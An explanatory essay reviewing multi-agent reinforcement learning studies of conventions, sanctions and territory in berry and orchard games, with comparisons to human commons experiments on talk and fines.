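Agents with different interests have a harder time settling on a convention, because each option suits some of them better than others. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) opens with David Hume's remark that people's respect for each other's possessions grows gradually out of convention and repeated experience, but its experiment is about planting. The agents are model-free, meaning that they learn from past rewards without reasoning about what others will do.

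In the game, 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, and the effect rises steeply, so everybody eats the most if the whole field is one colour. Agents can change the colour of an unripe plant, but this takes time they could spend eating. Each agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can also zap each other, which removes the target for 200 of the 8,000 steps in an episode.

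The measure of a convention is how far the mix of colours in the field departs from the mix of tastes in the group. If a quarter of the agents prefer red and red covers half of the field, some agents must be planting, or at least tolerating, a colour they like less.

They compared four starting points to separate the obstacles.

| Field at the start | Tastes | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One colour | All the same | Maximum harvest |
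| One colour | Four equal groups | Maximum harvest, with no zapping or replanting |
| Five colours | All the same | Lower harvest, because agents stopped planting early |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Lowest harvest, with more zapping |

Agents left a single-coloured field alone even when they preferred another colour, because changing it would have meant less food for them, though the behaviour resembles respect for what is already established. When agents had to create the convention themselves, they stopped planting once about 58% of the field was one colour, even if they all liked that colour best. Beyond that point, each agent did better to eat and leave the planting to others. Where tastes differed, the groups also replaced each other's planting. A large enough group with the same taste overcame this in some runs but not all.

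In longer training with blocs of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, red, the favourite of the largest bloc, gradually took over. Each bloc first planted its own favourite colour, but the blue bloc and later the yellow one switched to planting red. Total planting fell, which Köster and colleagues take as a sign that agents were learning not to undo each other's work.

An irrelevant visual difference could also settle the choice. When the four blocs were equal and the researchers made one colour of berry brighter than the rest, the agents chose that colour. A territorial claim marked in a vivid colour might therefore attract more attention than one in a dull colour, whether or not agents have learned anything about ownership.

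Zapping made agreement harder. The field came closer to a single colour when the researchers disabled the beam. Agents zapped each other more when walls divided the map into four quadrants. A beam that anyone can fire for any reason lets agents exclude competitors, but it doesn't by itself support a common rule.

These conventions were also slow to change. In one variant, the researchers drew the 24 players for each episode at random from 12 networks, so the largest bloc varied between episodes. The agents did not learn to switch to whichever colour suited the current group. Their convention was a habit learned over many episodes. A possession rule could also work as a habit, since "stay off painted walls" applies in every episode, but agents that learn this way would have trouble adjusting to strangers who follow a different rule.

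### Learning what the group punishes

In the planting game, a zap had no agreed meaning. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave it one in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. Whenever an agent is close enough to zap another, the program records whether it does and what it sees. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. All agents receive these records, but none can see the others' rewards or policies.

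Each agent then trains a classifier, a part of its network that predicts from a scene whether the group would approve or disapprove. The agent also has a built-in motive to punish whatever its classifier predicts the group disapproves of. If a few agents happen to zap those who plant blue, the others' classifiers learn the pattern and those agents start to zap blue planters too, which strengthens the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two games that required collective effort, groups with this design developed shared norms, free-rode less and earned more per agent.

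Norms that form this way depend partly on accidents early in training, and the researchers point out that a group can settle on a worse norm than it might otherwise have had. The agents' motive to punish as their group does is also built in. The experiments show how a norm can spread among agents with this motive, but not whether selfish learners would acquire it.

The mechanism could in principle turn self-defence into a rule about property. Each time an owner zapped an intruder for its own benefit, it would leave a record of disapproval. Other agents might learn that the group disapproves of standing on another agent's marked land, and begin to zap trespassers on land they have no stake in. The mechanism could also produce the opposite rule. If the strongest agents take land by zapping its owners, the records will show disapproval of owners who stay put.

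Counting every case where an agent doesn't fire as approval is also a problem, because the agent may be eating or may not have noticed the other one. Where agents rarely punish, a classifier would have trouble telling acts they tolerated from acts they ignored.

### Why a pointless rule helped

In an earlier line of work, researchers fixed the rule in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey it. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) put eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, in a field with enough berries that they don't have to compete. Each berry gives a reward of 4, but pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 from each berry. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry harmed it.

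Any agent can fire a punishing beam at a neighbour, in which case the shooter loses 20 reward and the target loses 35. In two of the three conditions, some berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one changes colour. Other agents can see this mark, but the marked agent can't. An agent that punishes a marked agent gains 15 instead of losing 20.

| Condition | Taboo berries |
| --- | --- |
| No rules | None |
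| Important rule | The poisonous berry |
| Important and silly rule | The poisonous berry and a harmless one |

Agents gain 15 points for shooting a marked target and lose 20 for shooting an unmarked one, so they have good reason to learn the difference. If they can't tell the two apart, shooting increases their expected reward only when more than 57% of targets are marked. Accordingly, the agents first learned to punish unmarked agents less often. For a potential offender, a taboo berry worth 4 points is not worth the risk if the chance of a 35-point punishment is above about 11%, and this threshold is lower if another berry is nearby.

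Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, and the group's total reward was higher even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Adding the taboo on a harmless berry raised the total again. This is surprising because that rule has no direct benefit and each punishment of a marked agent leaves the group 20 points worse off. Köster and colleagues suggest that the second taboo gives agents more marked targets on which to practise punishing, which works the same way whatever the offence. Once agents punish reliably, eating the poisonous berry quickly leads to a loss of points. Agents still have to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) published a later version as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

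The result depends on the designers, who chose the taboos, made offenders visible and rewarded the punishers. Köster and colleagues compare this with medieval Iceland, where a law speaker named an offence and anyone could then take the outlaw's property without repercussions. The agents learned to enforce the taboos and to avoid punishment, but they did not make the rules. The benefit of the silly rule is also likely to shrink when agents get enough practice from the important rule alone.

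### What a rule against trespass would need

The silly-rules paper names non-interference with other people's property as an example of a norm that directly benefits a group, but its agents have no property. Its design would transfer to territory fairly easily. Agents would need to see that someone had trespassed, and trespassers would need to lose more reward than they gained. Agents with no stake in the land would also have to punish trespassers for it to be safe while its owner is away.

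The paint in the Territory games only partly meets the first requirement, because it does not show who owned a wall before. Marking an agent that paints over another's wall would keep the offence visible for some time, as the colour change does in the berry field. All agents would have to interpret the mark the same way, because agents that disagree about who the offender is will punish each other.

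Punishment by third parties would relax the Bourgeois rule's condition that the cost of losing a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. Suppose an intruder who fights is fined F with probability s, whether or not it wins. A Hawk is the intruder half the time, so the condition becomes C + 2sF > V. With a prize of 6 and a cost of 4, the rule fails without fines but holds if the expected fine, sF, is above 1. Fines could therefore protect claims in worlds such as the orchard, where C is small. The desperado problem would remain unless the fine took something that an excluded agent still had.

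An agent needs a reason to spend time imposing a fine. In the hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues observed, enforcement needed no extra incentive, because a dominant agent played hawk for its own gain. A landowner defending its own patch also benefits directly. A third party that shoots a trespasser loses time and gains nothing, and in the studies above its motive came either from a reward for punishing or from a built-in motivation to agree with the group. With another motive, such as the chance to take over the trespasser's land, punishment would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary attack. This problem arises in Territory, where zapping frees all of the victim's walls for others to claim. A fixed fine that leaves the offender's walls alone would be better for studying respect for claims.

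An experiment could then compare a group in which trespass is marked and punishable with a group that has the same weapons but no marks. If only the group with marks left walls alone when their owner was far away, the owner's own threat could not be the reason. After training, the researchers could stop rewarding agents for punishing and let learning continue. If the agents then stopped punishing and soon afterwards began to take each other's walls, their restraint had depended on that reward.

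## How human groups divide the same kind of commons

Perolat and colleagues adapted their orchard from laboratory games that people had played for money. In these games, each participant steers an avatar around a shared field on a computer screen and collects tokens, which grow back faster where more are left. Marco Janssen and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied how communities manage fisheries and forests, ran several of these experiments. In some of them, participants could talk to each other, which the agents could not do.

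### Dividing the field by agreement

Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, had groups play three rounds on a shared field. The title refers to territorial use rights in fisheries, which reserve a stretch of water for particular fishers. Without communication, participants emptied the field quickly round after round. When they could talk face to face, they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. All three rounds were open access (anyone could harvest anywhere), so a player's plot was safe only as long as the others kept to the agreement.

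Perolat and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where territories "emerged spontaneously". The territories were spontaneous in that the experimenters didn't draw the borders, but the participants drew them by talking, and those who couldn't talk depleted the field. The experiment therefore doesn't show people arriving at territories by trial and error, the process the orchard is meant to model. It doesn't show the Bourgeois rule either, because a player's right to a plot came from the agreement, not from getting there first.

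The participants' earlier experience also affected the rules they made. Some had taken part in a previous experiment in which private property was one way of limiting the harvest. They made rules more effectively, but copied the property system they already knew. Participants without this experience needed an extra round to use the field equally well, and they invented a wider variety of rules. At least some of the territories therefore came from an idea people brought with them. The variety of rules among the inexperienced participants suggests that people also think of solutions other than dividing the land.

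Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, tested whether participants would pay to replace open access with private property, and half of them did. In the third round, after open access had returned, groups that had experienced private property made different decisions from groups that had not. Earnings rose in that round, but so did inequality. Whether the participants had chosen the property rule or the experimenters had imposed it made no significant difference. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality among learning agents where exclusion was easier, though they made exclusion easier by changing the walls rather than the rules.

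### Talk and fines in numbers

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues put 165 people into 33 groups of five, and each group shared a grid of 29 by 29 cells. Players moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to pick up a token worth 2 cents. The field started with 210 tokens, so about a quarter of the cells were full. A group that grabbed everything at once would collect a little more than 210 tokens. The best strategy is to keep half of the cells full for most of the period and then harvest everything just before the end, which yields about 665 tokens on average.

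Each group played six four-minute periods. In either the first three or the last three, members could chat by text before each period, fine each other during play, or both. In the other three, they could do neither. A fine cost the person who imposed it one token and the target two.

Groups that started without chat or fines emptied the field within about 90 seconds, and emptied it faster in the second and third periods than in the first. The orchard agents took about 900 episodes to reach the same tragedy phase, while people reached it in the first few minutes because they already knew how to collect things efficiently.

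Janssen and colleagues fitted a regression to the harvests in all 198 periods. Its coefficients give the following estimates for the middle period of each set of three.

| What the group could do | What it could do in the previous three periods | Estimated group harvest, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | Nothing (start of the session) | 279 |
| Fine | Neither | 276 |
| Talk | Neither | 424 |
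| Talk and fine | Neither | 416 |
| Neither talk nor fine | Fine | 247 |
| Neither talk nor fine | Talk | 400 |
| Neither talk nor fine | Talk and fine | 351 |

Talking raised the harvest by about half, to 64% of the maximum. Fines alone did not help. Their estimated immediate effect in the regression was 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22, and in a direct before-and-after comparison, earnings fell significantly once fines became available. Each treatment had only five or six groups, so small differences in the table mean little, but the effect of talking is about four times its standard error.

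Groups mostly used the chat to discuss when and where to harvest. They often agreed that nobody would harvest for a set length of time, which makes sense because the field starts at half its best density and has to grow before heavy harvesting. Like the clock-based turn-taking that Danassis and colleagues saw in their fishery, such a rule limits when people harvest without creating territories.

#### After the chat ended

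Groups that had talked in the first three periods harvested about 120 tokens more in later periods than groups that had never talked, although they could no longer talk or fine. Their earnings didn't drop significantly when the chat ended. This is the best evidence in either the human or the agent experiments that restraint can last without an immediate threat. But participants had learned how the resource worked and may have expected the others to keep cooperating, and it is unclear from the higher harvest how much each of these contributed. The same five people were also still playing together, so their agreement might not have survived a change of partners.

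The effect was weaker when groups had been able to fine as well as talk. Janssen and colleagues found that earnings later fell in groups that had used fines, but not in groups that could have used them and didn't. They conclude that punishment erodes agreements. But the groups chose whether to use fines, and a group with a cheater is more likely to use them, so cheating may have caused some of the decline.

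### Why the beam saved the apples and the fines did not

Tagging preserved the orchard by removing harvesters from play, whereas a fined player stays on the field and can keep collecting tokens. A fine therefore protects the resource only if it changes what the player does next.

Without chat, players who had been fined behaved no differently from the others afterwards, whereas with chat they slowed down. Janssen and colleagues explain that a fine without words is ambiguous, because the target can't tell whether it was for taking too much, moving too fast or being in the wrong place. Agents that learn norms from each other's zaps have a similar problem, but the beam in the orchard could protect the apples without the zapped agent understanding why it was hit.

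People also rarely used fines. Where fines were allowed, half of the periods had none, and the average was about three per period without chat and two with it. Each fine destroys three tokens in total, so three fines destroy only about nine, too little to explain the poor harvests. Participants who couldn't talk often held back from fining because they feared retaliation, and 13% of fines led the target to fine back. With chat, the rate was 9%, and participants no longer gave retaliation as a reason.

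Even if each fine had removed a player from the game, fines at this rate would have had little effect on the harvest. A time-out in the orchard lasts 2.5% of the episode, or 6 seconds of a four-minute period. Three such removals would take away 18 of the group's 1,200 player-seconds of harvesting, or 1.5%. Tagging therefore has to be very frequent to relieve the pressure on the apples. The agents had a reason to tag that often because they gained from each removal, whereas a human player who fined somebody only lost a token.

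A fine is also a poor way to defend land. When groups couldn't talk, each player collected roughly 56 tokens in the 90 seconds before the field was empty, or about two tokens every three seconds. An intruder could therefore recover a two-token fine in about three seconds of harvesting. An owner who fined the intruder every three seconds would pay one token each time, about half of what the owner could collect in that time. Owners could in principle drive intruders out this way, but it would be so expensive that any lasting territory in this game would probably depend on the intruder's agreement.

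Perolat and colleagues argue that replacing fines with a beam is more realistic, because the beam acts inside the game and not just on the scores. This is a fair argument if the aim is to study exclusion, since people do keep others off land physically. But the beam both punishes a rival and protects the resource, so it is hard to compare the agents' results with experiments in which punishment works only by changing behaviour.

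### Other differences between the games

| | People in the 2010 experiment | Agents in the 2017 orchard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 5 | 12 |
| Amount of play | 6 periods of 4 minutes | Thousands of episodes of 1,000 steps |
| Collecting | A separate key press | Walking onto an apple |
| Communication | Chat before some periods | None |
| Sanction | Pay 1 token, and the target loses 2 | Fire a beam that removes the target for 25 steps |
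| Knowledge at the start | Everyday ideas about sharing, fairness and property | None, and random actions |

The amount of play probably matters most. The agents' harvests began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. At four minutes per game, people would need 100 hours to play that many, but the participants played for only 24 minutes. The silent human groups therefore show only how people start out. If they had played for weeks, they might have developed a pattern without talking. The agents also learn only from rewards, while a person who sees the field go empty can work out why and try something else in the next period.

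The participants in these short sessions already knew about property, but they still depleted the field when they couldn't talk. Knowing that others might respect a claim is of little use if nobody knows which areas are claimed or whether the rest of the group agrees. People can settle this in a few chat messages, whereas independent learners have to adjust to each other over many episodes.

How players collect resources also affects how an owner should treat a visitor. People collect only when they press the space bar, so they can walk across someone else's plot without damaging it. The agents pick apples automatically by moving over them, so an agent crossing a full cluster eats part of it. An agent guarding a patch therefore has good reason to fire at anyone who enters, even a rival that is only passing through.

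People used sanctions for a wider range of reasons than the orchard agents did. When participants could talk, they fined each other mainly for breaking agreements. When they couldn't, they fined players for going too fast or having too many tokens. Demir and colleagues saw similar targeting of the richest player in agents whose reward included a penalty for unequal returns. A purely selfish agent's reward doesn't depend on other agents' totals, so when it tags a successful harvester, the more likely reason is to get the apples nearby.

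### What the human results can say about agents' territories

Groups of people who couldn't talk also emptied the field, despite their advantages in planning and general knowledge. This supports the idea that overharvesting comes from the structure of the game and not from a weakness of the learning algorithm.

Comparisons with human groups are much less useful for explaining why agents form territories, because the two games offered different options. People could agree on borders but had only a weak and expensive way to enforce them by force, while the agents had a strong weapon and no way to make an agreement. It is therefore unsurprising that people negotiated and agents fought, and the difference reveals little about how either would behave with the other's options. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. The orchard results support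 that conclusion for sustainability, but they don't show that trial and error also produces the kind of borders that people agree on.

A better comparison would give both groups the same options. People could play with a beam and no chat for long enough to get good at using it. If they also ended up with one player guarding each rich area, that would suggest that the beam and the map explain the agents' territories. The agents could play with fines instead of a beam. Selfish learners would probably stop issuing fines, because a fine costs the owner a token and leaves the rival in place. The owner would benefit only if the intruder learned to stay away, and that benefit might come many episodes later. If territories formed anyway, it would be hard to explain them by force.

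Some groundwork for such a comparison exists. The Computational Model Library's *Token Foraging in a Commons Dilemma* simulates four players on a 28-by-28 grid in four-minute rounds and aims to reproduce how participants behaved in these experiments. Trained agents could play on the same grid under the same rules, which would remove the differences in map and group size. Researchers could then compare where people and agents harvest as well as how much.

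Neither the token games nor the orchard tested whether players yield to whoever was there first. Testing this requires changing who holds the resource while keeping everything else the same, as Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti did in a laboratory Hawk-Dove game with people to study how a property convention might emerge. In the token game, an experimenter could let one player harvest an area alone for a minute before the others join, then repeat this with a different player in the same area. If the newcomers stayed out both times without having talked, they would be responding to possession itself. The same test would work for agents.
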